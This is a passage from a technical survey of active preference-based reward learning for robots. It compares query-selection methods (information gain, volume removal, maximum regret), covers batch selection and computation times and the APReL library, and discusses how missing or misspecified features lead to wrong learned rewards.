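The formula counts a question as easy when the rewards of the two options are far apart. It doesn't account for how long or confusing the clips are to watch, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

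### Tests with simulated and real people

For the simulations, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 random sets of true weights and used the choice model to generate answers. They tested four tasks, which were an abstract linear system with six features, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a Fetch robot arm. Both methods chose from the same 500,000 random queries. In all four tasks, the alignment score rose faster when queries were chosen by information gain than by the other method, whether or not "about equal" was an allowed answer.

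Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on. In the driving task without the button, the simulated users made an average of 3.5 mistakes with information gain and 5.3 with volume removal. Much of this difference came from volume removal choosing unusually hard questions, since information gain was only slightly better than random questions.

Fifteen people then answered questions about simulated driving and tossing, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. They first ranked plain-language descriptions of the features, a step meant to encourage consistent answers. Each person received 30 questions in random order, half from each method, without knowing which method had produced each question. After every question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

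Participants found the information gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). After those two tasks, they compared one trajectory from each method, optimised for the weights it had learned, and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long. The study is good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal for real people. But it included no random questions, so it doesn't show how much active selection helps people compared with asking at random.

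Information gain became the standard method for comparison, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies it to reward networks. But which questions have the highest information gain depends on the starting belief. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a person who demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee but pays little attention to how close it is to someone nearby. A belief based on that demonstration may be wrong about this distance with high confidence, and the first few questions then go towards correcting it.

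Merker and colleagues estimate from the demonstrations which features the person handled consistently. They keep the belief as it is for those features, make it flat for features the person neglected, and concentrate it near zero for features a language model labels irrelevant. The unchanged information gain formula then selects questions about the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few queries.

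The method also includes an explanation asking the person to focus on the neglected features. In a user study, the new prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward. The update assumes that people follow the explanation completely, so if someone still cares about another feature when answering, the system will attribute that preference to the wrong feature.

### When to stop

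Information gain also provides a way to decide when another question isn't worth the person's time. The designer gives each query a cost c(Q), measured in bits, and the system picks the query with the highest value of

I(w; q) − c(Q).

The system stops when every remaining question is worth less than it costs. Suppose that (2, −1) and (1, 2) are the only available questions and each costs 0.2 bits. The system asks (2, −1) first, which is worth 0.21 bits. If the answer is A, it then stops, because the best remaining question is worth only 0.18 bits.

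The cost assigned to each question can also favour questions that are easier to interpret. In one simulation, Bıyık and colleagues gave a question a lower cost when one feature differed much more than the others. They used 100 simulated users to choose baseline costs that would stop the process once the alignment score had levelled off. With 100 new simulated users, the stopping rule achieved close to the best total of information minus cost. The human participants all answered a fixed number of questions, so the study didn't test whether people find the rule's stopping point sensible.

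Bıyık and colleagues present a proof that this rule is optimal. The proof relies on the fact that a query's average information gain can't increase after other queries. That is enough if all the questions are fixed in advance, but the system chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and a surprising answer can make a particular query much more valuable.

For example, suppose that one candidate w has a probability of 98%, two others have 1% each, and people answer without error. One query separates the likely candidate from the other two and gains 0.14 bits on average. Another separates the two unlikely candidates and gains 0.08 bits on average, but it would gain a full bit if the first query had already ruled out the likely candidate. At a cost of 0.15 bits per question, the rule stops immediately. But asking the first query, and then the second only if the first rules out the likely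 candidate, would gain 0.161 bits on average at an average cost of 0.153. The rule can therefore stop slightly too soon.

The same example shows why the greedy guarantee for volume removal doesn't carry over to information gain. The 2019 paper included a similar guarantee for information gain, based on a theorem about fixed sets of questions. The 2021 article withdrew it because information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular. Its advantage over volume removal is therefore supported by experiments rather than by a theorem about how fast it learns.

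### Different weights, same behaviour

Volume removal and information gain are both meant to narrow down w, but the user sees only the robot's behaviour. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith drew 3,000 random weight vectors for the driving task and planned the best path for each. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the paths fell into a few clusters. Many different weights led to nearly the same path, so questions that distinguish between them waste the user's time.

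Their method, published in 2020, asks how bad it would be to plan with the wrong weights. They use costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. Let P be the best path under weights w_P, and Q the best path under w_Q. The regret of using P when w_Q is correct is

r(w_P, w_Q) = c(P, w_Q) / c(Q, w_Q),

the cost of P divided by the lowest possible cost. The system picks the pair of weights with the highest value of

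p(w_P) · p(w_Q) · [r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P)],

where p is the current posterior probability, and asks the person to choose between P and Q. The pair with the top score consists of two plausible sets of weights for which a mix-up would be expensive.

Suppose that w_P has a probability of 0.6 and w_Q has 0.2. Path P costs 10 under w_P and 30 under w_Q, while Q costs 15 and 12. The regret is 30/12 = 2.5 for P under w_Q and 15/10 = 1.5 for Q under w_P, so the score is 0.6 × 0.2 × (2.5 + 1.5) = 0.48. As printed, the formula has a flaw much like that of volume removal. If the system pairs w_P with itself, both ratios are 1 and the score is 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.72, so the system would choose a query with two identical paths. Subtracting 1 from each ratio fixes this. In the driving experiments, which used rewards instead of costs, Wilde and colleagues defined regret so that identical paths score zero.

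Experiments with simulated users compared maximum regret with information gain over ten questions, with each experiment repeated 200 times. In driving with four features, information gain learned the weights more accurately, but maximum regret found good paths sooner, between the second and eighth questions. By the end the two were about equal.

Maximum regret did better on the more complex tasks. With extra driving features, its average path error was close to zero after eight questions, while the median error for information gain was still about 5% after ten. In the third task, a mobile robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that a user might want it to use or avoid. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. Information gain had an average error of about 15% after eight questions, although its median error was zero. Neither method learned the weights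 well.

The questions were also easier to answer, even though the formula has no term for ease. In the four-feature driving task, simulated users picked the option that was truly better for them with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for questions chosen by information gain. Two paths tend to have clearly different rewards when mixing them up would lead to a much worse result.

However, the method needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights. Wilde and colleagues prepared 200 weight vectors with their best paths in advance, and in the driving tasks their optimiser sometimes returned a path that wasn't the best. The method also learns which paths are good in the training scene, which may not be enough elsewhere. When Wilde and colleagues moved the other car to five new starting positions, path error in the original scene had a correlation of 0.92 with path error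 in the new ones, while weight error had a correlation of only 0.28. But when the mobile robot's start and goal changed, neither measure showed a correlation, because what the robot had learned about one part of the building didn't apply to another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also found a much weaker correlation between situations in later driving experiments.

### Choosing what counts as the same reward

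Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences between rewards matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two rewards are equivalent for the purpose at hand. Since the true reward is unknown, the system draws pairs of rewards from its belief and looks for the question that should make them agree most. The score of a query is

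Σ_q E[P(q | w) · P(q | w′) · f(w, w′)] / p_q,

where w and w′ are independent samples from the current belief. For each possible answer, the two probabilities give more weight to pairs of rewards that would both have predicted it. The score therefore equals the expected agreement after the update, but the system doesn't have to draw new samples for every possible answer.

Suppose the four-candidate system has to make only one decision, between two drives whose feature difference is (1, 2). The first three candidates assign a higher reward to the drive that is faster and keeps a greater distance, while (0.71, −0.71) assigns a higher reward to the other. Let f be 1 if two candidates rank the drives the same way and 0 otherwise. Before any questions, the expected value of f is 0.625. Asking (2, −1) raises it to 0.65, and asking (1, 2) raises it to 0.71. Maximizing information gain would select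 (2, −1) because it provides more bits, but some of those bits only help distinguish between the three candidates that lead to the same decision.

Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. The first measures how well each reward predicts the choices that the other would lead to. The second uses EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores certain changes that don't affect the best behaviour. The third compares how two rewards rank a set of trajectories, taking into account the size of the differences. The queries or trajectories used in f can come from the setting where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions about a different setting. Information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w, though f then also depends on the answers so far.

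All three experiments involved such a change of setting. The first used artificial trajectories with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the new setting. In the second, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the learned reward then had to work for a different model of arm. The third used Reddit comments about pets to learn a reward for judging writing, then applied it to comments about philosophy. The new methods beat information gain in every experiment, by a reported margin of up to 85%.

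All the answers were simulated. Even for the Reddit comments, the "true" preferences were random weights on features such as readability and sentiment. Each experiment also changed the setting, so the results don't show how much the method helps when the questions already resemble the final task. In the Reddit experiment, the version of f based on predicting choices eventually did better on the ranking measure than the version designed for that measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest greedy selection may be the reason.

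*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) also starts from the intended use of the reward, but chooses the feedback that would most reduce the remaining ambiguity in the worst case, rather than on average.

### What one-step selection misses

A greedy system scores each question without considering whether it would make later questions more useful. Suppose that a person has two unknown yes-or-no preferences, independent and evenly balanced, and the robot's decision depends only on whether they match. Learning one preference gives no information about whether they match, so a score based on the decision gives the first question a value of zero, even though the two answers together determine the decision. *Depth or Description?* (2026) uses a larger version of this parity problem to show that whether greedy selection is near-optimal depends on the objective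 as well as the task.

Information gain about w handles this example well, because each answer gives one bit about the preferences themselves. Focusing on behaviour avoids questions about irrelevant differences between weights, but it can undervalue a question that only becomes relevant once the system has another answer. Ellis and colleagues' guarantee that greedy selection is near-optimal holds only if f makes expected agreement adaptive submodular, and they note that common acquisition functions in this field lack that property.

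Research on a related problem, choosing which measurements to take before making a prediction, offers a partial solution. Equivalence class edge cutting scores a question by how many pairs of hypotheses it separates, counting only pairs that would lead to different decisions. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) explains that greedy selection with this score approximates looking several steps ahead, but can still be suboptimal for the designer's original goal. The method's guarantee can also be too weak to help. On the smallest parity task in *Depth or Description?*, the bound requires about 28 tests, but the task allows only three.

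*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) instead estimates how much a query will help settle the person's preferences after the system has updated its beliefs about both the reward and the outcomes of its actions. Also considering the query after that would take far more computation. With a pool of 500,000 queries and two possible answers to each, a full search two steps ahead would score 500 billion second queries before asking the first.

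## Computing queries fast enough for a person to answer

Even without looking ahead, a computer can take longer to choose a question than a person takes to answer it. In Bıyık and Sadigh's 2018 experiments, choosing one question took 79 seconds in the driving task and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. DemPref's users complained about waits of about 45 seconds. At 79 seconds per question, a person answering 70 driving questions would wait an hour and a half, in addition to the time spent watching the clips.

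### Why one query takes minutes

The long waits come from query synthesis, the approach that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017. An optimiser builds both trajectories from scratch instead of picking them from a list. In a simulator without randomness, the starting state and the actions determine everything that happens, so these are all the optimiser has to choose. The two clips share a starting state, but each has its own sequence of actions. The number of values to choose is therefore

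2 × (number of time steps) × (action dimension) + (state dimension),

where the action dimension is the number of controls the machine sets at each step. In the 2024 experiments by Biyik and colleagues, the car has two controls and each clip lasts five steps, so the actions contribute 20 values. The Fetch robot arm has seven controls and 19 steps, which makes 266. These clips are short because the researchers cut them down to keep synthesis manageable. A ten-second drive with ten decisions per second would have 400 values, plus the starting state.

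To score each candidate pair, the optimiser simulates both trajectories, computes ψ and averages the acquisition function's terms over about 1,000 sampled weights. It then adjusts the actions to raise the score, and repeats until small adjustments no longer help. Because the score can have many peaks, the optimiser may stop at a query far from the best one.

Once the person answers, the belief changes, and the Metropolis sampler has to draw a new set of weights before the next search can begin. A system could prepare one follow-up question for each possible answer while the person watches the clips. But that would double the computation and shorten the wait by at most the time the person spends watching.

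### A pool of ready-made queries

One remedy is to do the simulation in advance. Bıyık and Sadigh generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories, computed ψ once for each pair, and reused this query pool for every question in every experiment. Choosing a question then only requires scoring the stored values of ψ under the current belief. With 1,000 sampled weights, this takes 500 million evaluations of the choice model, but they are independent, so many processors can share them. The work is proportional to the size of the pool and doesn't depend on the length of the clips.

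Random actions produce mostly bad behaviour, so a pool of random drives may not contain any good ones. Biyik and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for learning the weights, as long as the pairs cover the space of features well. Someone choosing between two bad drives still shows how they weigh speed against distance.

A pool can miss the most informative query, which may lie between the stored ones, but synthesis doesn't reliably find it either. On two of the simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object, synthesised queries led to worse learning than queries from the pool. Biyik and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser failing in the continuous space.

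### Ten questions at a time

With a pool, the system still has to run the sampler and score 500,000 queries after every answer. The other remedy is to do this once per batch. The system picks ten queries using the current belief, asks them all, and then updates. Several people can also answer parts of a batch at the same time, provided they have the same preferences.

The ten questions that are best individually are often nearly identical, which makes them a poor set to ask together. With the four candidate weights from the earlier example, all equally likely, the query (4, −8) gives 0.89 bits of information, and so does a near copy of it. Together they give only 1.00 bit, because the second answer mostly repeats the first. The query (4, 8) gives just 0.68 bits by itself, but (4, −8) and (4, 8) together give 1.29 bits.

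Ideally, the system would choose the batch whose ten answers are jointly most informative. Even a pool of only the 200 queries with the highest individual scores contains about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ possible batches of ten, and each batch has 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Bıyık and Sadigh proposed four shortcuts in 2018.

Greedy selection, the simplest method, takes the ten queries with the highest individual scores. It is also the most likely to pick queries that are nearly the same.

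Medoid selection takes the best 200 queries and groups their ψ vectors into ten clusters. The person then answers one query from each cluster, the medoid, which is the member with the smallest average distance to the others. The cluster's average ψ wouldn't work because there may be no pair of physically possible trajectories with exactly that ψ.

Boundary medoid selection first finds the convex hull of the 200 queries, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and discards every query inside it. It then clusters only the queries on the boundary, which tends to spread the chosen ones further apart.

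Successive elimination finds the two closest queries among the 200 and deletes the one with the lower score. It repeats this until ten are left. It deletes a query only if a close neighbour has a higher score, so the highest-scoring query always survives.

In a 2019 preprint, Biyik and colleagues added a fifth method, based on determinantal point processes (DPPs), which are probability distributions over sets that favour variety. They define the similarity of two queries as

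Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / (2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical queries and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. If qᵢ is the information gain of query i, the entries of a matrix L are

Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ Sᵢⱼ qⱼ.

The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its queries. For a batch of two, this determinant is

qᵢ² qⱼ² (1 − Sᵢⱼ²),

so it is large when both queries are informative and zero when they are identical. Two queries worth 0.89 bits each with a similarity of 0.99 get a value of 0.012. Replacing one of them with a query worth 0.68 bits and a similarity of 0.1 raises the value to 0.36.

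Finding the most probable batch is NP-hard, so the algorithm builds one by repeatedly adding whichever query gives the largest determinant, until it has ten. Biyik and colleagues also devised a slower algorithm with a better theoretical guarantee. It did at least as well in 93% of tests with batches of three and 97% with batches of 20, but they judged it too slow for regular use.

Their 2024 paper compared the methods on five simulated tasks, using 100 random sets of true weights and users who never made mistakes. The DPP method learned fastest on every task except landing the spacecraft, where successive elimination did better. Successive elimination came second overall, followed in order by a general-purpose randomised search with a time limit, boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. Greedy selection is the method that ignores diversity, so its last place supports the case for diversity.

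All these methods may treat a question and its mirror image as two very different questions. Swapping the two clips turns ψ into −ψ without changing the question, but the published distance formula puts ψ and −ψ far apart. A builder can avoid this by comparing each query with both versions of every other query.

### The timings

The table gives the average computing time per query in seconds. The batch columns show successive elimination for 2018 and the DPP method for 2024. The second column gives the number of action values in the 2024 tasks, excluding the starting state.

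| Task | Action values per query | 2018, one at a time | 2018, batches of ten | 2024, one at a time | 2024, batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 79.2 | 5.5 | 36.4 | 2.9 |
| Tossing an object | 8 | 149.3 | 3.9 | 46.2 | 2.9 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 20 | 177.4 | 4.1 | 69.4 | 3.0 |
| Swimming robot | 48 | 188.9 | 4.1 | 146.3 | 2.9 |
| Car climbing a hill | – | 96.4 | 3.8 | – | – |
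| Fetch robot arm | 266 | – | – | not feasible | 3.4 |

A post by the Stanford AI Lab puts the 2018 speed-up at 15 to 50 times, and the 2024 figures give about the same range. For the Fetch arm, the optimiser couldn't synthesise queries in a reasonable time. Synthesis time depends on more than the number of values. Tossing has the fewest, but its queries took longer to synthesise than those for driving, probably because each simulation is slower.

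Besides batching, the methods differ in where their queries come from, since the one-at-a-time method synthesises them while the batch methods select them from a pool. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the timings, but argue that a one-at-a-time method would be slow even with a pool, because it would have to run the sampler and score the pool for every question.

The reported figures allow a rough check. The time given per question is the time for a whole batch divided by ten, so a driving batch took about 29 seconds. Greedy selection took almost exactly as long as the DPP method, so nearly all of this time was spent on sampling and scoring rather than on making the batch diverse. Choosing one question at a time from the same pool would therefore take roughly 29 seconds per question, compared with 36 for synthesis. In the driving task, almost all of the speed-up comes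 from batching. For the swimming robot, choosing from the pool would by itself cut the time per question from 146 seconds to about 29, and batching would account for the rest of the speed-up.

By the same arithmetic, the person waits about half a minute after every tenth answer and almost not at all in between. The total saving is smaller than the table suggests, because the table's figures leave out the time people spend watching and deciding. If that takes 20 seconds per question, batching cuts the total for a driving query from 56 seconds to 23, a factor of 2.5 rather than 13.

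### What batches cost in extra questions

The last question in a batch of ten uses a belief that is nine answers out of date. Bıyık and Sadigh proved a limit on how many extra questions this can require for greedy selection and successive elimination. The earlier guarantee for volume removal still holds, but its bound on the number of questions is multiplied by the batch size. For batches of ten and 95% of the volume, the bound rises from three times as many questions as the best strategy needs to 30 times as many. The proof assumes that nine of the ten questions in each batch achieve nothing, and it measures success by volume removed, which even a useless question can increase.

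In simulations on an artificial task where the actions are the features, which makes optimisation easy, Bıyık found that generating questions one at a time learned significantly more per question than successive elimination (p < 0.05). Both beat random questions. When Bıyık and colleagues plotted learning against computing time over the first four minutes, the DPP method was clearly ahead of both one-at-a-time generation and random selection. But the simulated users answered instantly, which favours whichever method gets through the most questions.

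A fixed batch size may not be best, because the first few answers are the most informative and each one changes which question should come next. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger as the belief settles.

The ten-person study of driving and tossing preferences described earlier used successive elimination with batches of ten. Each person answered 150 questions per task, but the researchers judged that 70 were enough for safe and sensible driving and 100 for the tossing task. At the 2018 speeds, choosing 70 driving questions takes about six minutes of computing in batches, compared with 92 minutes one at a time. Choosing 100 tossing questions takes about six and a half minutes in batches and just over four hours one at a time, although one-at-a-time selection might have needed fewer questions.

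These question counts are rough because they come from looking at the resulting behaviour rather than from a test on new answers. In the driving check, the researchers also fixed the car's speed and let the system choose only the steering, so the weight it had learned for speed couldn't affect the result. The study shows that batches are practical for people, but it doesn't show how many extra questions they require, because every participant answered questions from the same method.

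### Better candidates than random ones

A pool of random trajectories works less well when the task is long. A delivery robot that moves at random for a thousand steps will mostly wander around its starting point, so few of its clips will show a choice between a short route over gravel and a longer one on pavement. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of pools and also reports that direct synthesis tends to get stuck at local peaks.

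CRED draws many weight vectors from the current belief and keeps a few that point in very different directions. For each one, a planner finds the trajectory that would be best if those were the person's true weights. CRED then computes the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and asks the person about the pair with the highest gain. The maximum regret method also compares the best trajectories for different weights, but CRED scores the pairs by information gain.

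CRED also searches for an imagined layout of the robot's surroundings in which the best pair of routes is as informative as possible. This helps because, if the real surroundings contain no gravel, no choice between routes there can reveal how much the person minds it. In simulation and a user study, Tung and colleagues found that CRED learned rewards more accurately than earlier methods, and participants reported less mental effort. However, with ten weight vectors and 20 candidate layouts, the system would have to solve 200 planning problems before each question.

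*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the search by using a different model of preferences. It represents each item and the person as points in space, and assumes that people prefer the item closer to them. The belief about the person's position is a normal distribution. Information gain is high when the system is uncertain about the answer but the person is certain. The system is most uncertain when the midpoint between the two items is at the centre of the belief, and the person is most certain when the items lie along the direction in which the belief is most spread out. A one-dimensional search then finds the distance between the items. This distance should be moderate, because the model assumes that people find it hard to compare items that are very similar or completely different.

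With S sampled positions and d dimensions, this takes on the order of S·d² operations, while scoring a pool of P pairs takes P·S·d. For 1,000 samples, four dimensions and 500,000 pairs, that is 16,000 operations compared with two billion.

The ideal pair may not exist. This isn't a problem when Nadagouda and colleagues tune a simulated robot's controller settings, because any combination of numbers is a valid item. But a car's trajectories have to obey physics, so the system would have to find a real pair close to the ideal one. Replacing each item with its nearest neighbour can fail, for instance if the two neighbours are almost the same. For problems with few dimensions, the researchers instead use a quick approximation of how much information each available pair would lose compared with the ideal pair, then compute the exact information gain only for the closest matches. If the system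 keeps 1% of the pairs, this takes about 28 million operations in the same example, roughly a seventieth of the work of scoring the whole pool. They tested their methods on artificial data, text summaries and controller tuning, but not on learning weights for trajectory features.

### What a builder needs

A working system has six parts. Bıyık and colleagues designed their APReL library to provide most of them, in Python.

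| Part | What it does | What APReL provides |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Turns actions into trajectories | Nothing; the builder supplies any environment that follows the OpenAI Gym standard |
| Feature code | Turns a trajectory into a few numbers | Nothing; the builder writes this function |
| Choice model | Gives the probability of each answer | The logistic model, with room for others |
| Sampler | Draws weights from the posterior | A ready-made sampler |
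| Optimiser | Picks the next question or batch | Selection from a fixed set of trajectories, with all five batch methods |
| Interface | Shows the clips and records the answers | A basic version that plays the clips and asks for a choice |

The optimiser comes with five acquisition functions, which are volume removal, information gain, maximum regret, disagreement and Thompson sampling. Disagreement looks for two likely weight vectors that conflict as much as possible. Thompson sampling is meant to find the best trajectory quickly rather than to learn the whole reward. People can also press "about equal" or rank several trajectories. The library doesn't include query synthesis from scratch, so a builder who wants it has to write an optimiser for it.

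APReL's *Example* shows that a small problem requires little code. A car in a valley has to reach a flag at the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The feature function returns the car's lowest position, highest position and average speed, each rescaled to a similar range. The library generates ten random trajectories, which make 45 possible pairs, and chooses ten questions by information gain. After one of the developers answered them, the average weights were about −0.28, 0.73 and 0.62. The learned reward therefore favours backing up to gain momentum, going far forward and going fast.

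The developers then trained a controller on this reward with a separate reinforcement learning program, and the car reached the flag. APReL doesn't do this step, so a builder also needs a planner or a learning algorithm to turn the weights into behaviour. The example demonstrates the method but doesn't test it, since one person who knew the goal gave all the answers. It also benefits from three features that fit the task closely.

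The main practical problem in 2026 is the library's age. APReL relies on OpenAI Gym, which OpenAI stopped maintaining after several changes that broke older code, according to PyTorch's documentation. Its successor, Gymnasium, is still under development, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) list version 1.3.0, released on 22 April 2026. The original APReL documentation still has a 2021 copyright date and instructions to import the old Gym. Its example also has a small mistake, setting an environment's random seed before creating the environment.

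Bıyık's Lira Lab at the University of Southern California hosts APReL_gymnasium, a copy of the library that the lab updated to work with Gymnasium. This version is a better starting point for a new project. In 2021, Bıyık and colleagues planned to add Gaussian processes and neural network rewards, but APReL's *Overview* still describes Gaussian processes as something users can implement themselves.

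## Where the features come from, and what happens when they are wrong

Every question count so far starts after the designer has written the features, and writing them settles most of what the system can learn. The counts don't include this work or show what happens if the designer forgets a feature.

### What the designer has already put in

The driving formulas contain much information that participants did not supply. The lane feature requires the position of each lane centre, the speed feature fixes a desired speed, and the factors 7 and 3 in the distance feature match the shape of a car. Katz and colleagues also wrote each feature so that higher is better, and allowed only non-negative weights. With four features, this rules out fifteen sixteenths of the unit ball before the first question. Learning these four signs from comparisons would take at least four answers, since each answer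 carries at most one bit.

Katz and colleagues point out that features can fail to cover what a user cares about, be too crude to tell users apart, or have the wrong mathematical form. An error in the form is easy to miss. In a kitchen scene that Merker and colleagues built, the stove feature is the distance from the robot's hand to the centre of the cooktop, so the hand can pass close to the stove's edge and still score well.

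*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up its distance from the table at every point of the path. By that formula, the best way to carry a cup from a shelf to the table is to lower it to table height at once and keep it there. Most of the 12 participants lowered the cup gradually, so the formula made sensible demonstrations look poor.

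### A missing feature and a confident mistake

A hypothetical passenger cares only about gentle braking, but the system knows only one feature, speed. In every query, one drive is faster by one unit. The passenger always picks the gentler drive, which is also the faster one in 80% of the pairs because a car that brakes hard loses speed.

The system starts with three equally likely candidates: w = 1 (likes speed), w = 0 (doesn't care) and w = −1 (dislikes speed). The correct one is w = 0. The passenger picks the faster drive in 16 of the first 20 queries. Under w = 1, each faster pick has a probability of 0.73 and each slower pick 0.27. Under w = 0, every pick has a probability of 0.5. After these 20 queries, the posterior probability of w = 1 is 97%, and that of w = 0 is less than 3%. After 40 queries with the same proportion of faster picks, the probability of w = 1 is 99.9%.

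More questions therefore make the mistake worse. Keeping a full probability distribution doesn't prevent it, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, and here they are all wrong about why the passenger chose as they did. Choosing questions by information gain doesn't help either, because none of the candidates involves braking and the system therefore has no reason to look for a pair of drives that separates speed from gentleness.

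The planner then looks for the fastest drive, which may well stay fast until the last moment and then brake hard. The faster drives in the clips were also gentler, but this no longer holds once the system optimises for speed alone.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu and Bajcsy, 2018) illustrates the same mistake with a robot arm. A person pushes the arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes its distance from the table, so it wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

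### Noticing that no reward fits

If a person's behaviour looks unlikely under every available reward, the features may be incomplete. Bobu and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into a calculation. They use the same model of demonstrations as DemPref, in which β measures how closely a person's performance follows their preferences. But their robot learns β along with w, which always has length one, instead of keeping β fixed. If every w is most probable at a low β, none of the available rewards explains what the person did, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input.

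In a test of this, 12 people guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to a high β for the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the probability spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

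The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that those participants cared about the laptop. As in the passenger example, no calculation can detect this error from those demonstrations alone, because the wrong reward explains them. Other participants went past the laptop without avoiding it, and their demonstrations showed that a feature was missing.

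A person can also correct the robot by pushing it while it moves. For this case, Bobu and colleagues use a faster estimate,

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. Someone who wants the arm closer to the table pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β̂ is high. A sideways push may also lower the arm slightly, but a much gentler downward push would have had the same effect. In that case β̂ is low, and the robot barely changes its weights.

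In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that either had or lacked the relevant feature. Estimating β led to significantly better behaviour than trusting every push when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when it was present. Participants noticed less unwanted learning (p = 0.0046), but they did not report that the robot understood the task better. That makes sense, because detecting a missing feature prevents damage without teaching the robot what the person wants.

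Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on demonstrations and corrections, but it is harder to apply to comparisons. A single demonstration can contradict every available reward, whereas almost any single answer of "A" or "B" fits some weight vector, so only a pattern of answers can reveal the problem.

In the linear choice model, the length of w plays the role of β. The best-fitting length for the braking passenger is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Someone who loves speed but gives the wrong answer one time in five would produce the same number. Repeating some questions can tell the two apart, because only the careless speed-lover will sometimes change their answer. The passenger answers repeated questions consistently, but will give opposite answers to two pairs of clips with the same ψ if the braking differs.

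### Asking which feature mattered

A person who chooses between two drives usually knows why. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with the question of which feature was most responsible for the choice. They model the answer as

P(feature i) ∝ exp(β w_i |ψ_i|),

so people usually name the feature with the largest weighted difference, and β measures how reliably they do so. The system multiplies this probability by that of the comparison and updates the belief as usual.

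In the four-feature driving example, the person's choice of B raised the probability of the cautious driver from 50% to 72%. If the person adds that the distance to the other car mattered most, that probability rises to 88%, because with β = 1 the cautious driver would say this 83% of the time and the hurried driver 30%.

Basu and colleagues used seven driving features and chose queries from a pool of 7,000 by volume removal. Ten students each answered 20 ordinary queries and 20 with the extra question, which they could skip. In ten new driving scenes, each student then compared the best trajectories under the two rewards learned from their answers. They preferred the trajectory from the reward learned with the extra question 74% of the time. Both methods used the same number of queries, but those with the extra question required up to twice as many answers, so it isn't clear how much time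 the extra question saves.

The extra question seemed to make the comparisons themselves more reliable. In a pilot study with a few users, the fitted consistency of their choices was 5.65 with the extra question and 1.6 without it. At those values, a user would choose a drive that is better by half a unit of reward 94% of the time with the question and 69% of the time without it. Basu and colleagues suggest that the selected queries may have been easier because the drives in each query differed in very few features.

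In simulation, the system learned better when users could skip a question by saying "I don't know". But learning became much worse when Basu and colleagues also built this option into the rule for selecting questions. They suspect that the option interacts badly with volume removal.

The main limitation is that people can only choose from the features on the list. The passenger who cares about braking would have to name speed or skip the question. A "something else" button would be a simple way to find out that a feature is missing.

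### Training a network to supply a feature

Katz and colleagues instead use the comparisons to learn a new feature. They keep the four hand-written driving features and add a fifth, the output of a small neural network. The network's inputs are the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car.

Fifteen people each answered 100 queries chosen using only the hand-written features. Katz and colleagues did not use information gain to choose the queries because it produced unrealistic questions, such as a choice between repeatedly hitting the other car and leaving the road to drive backwards. Instead, each query compared the best trajectories for two different but plausible weight vectors. They then trained the network and the five weights together on 70 of the answers, and used the other 30 to pick the best five of 40 training runs.

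On 75 new queries, the extra feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of the 15 people, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the person whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. With only the four original features, the best drives were nearly identical for almost everyone, and adding the fifth made them visibly different.

This takes no effort from the user beyond answering the questions, but the answers provide little data. A network with four inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has about 600 parameters, while 70 answers contain at most 70 bits. Learning more than one extra feature gave no significant improvement, and Katz and colleagues suspect that a reward made only of learned features might need too much data.

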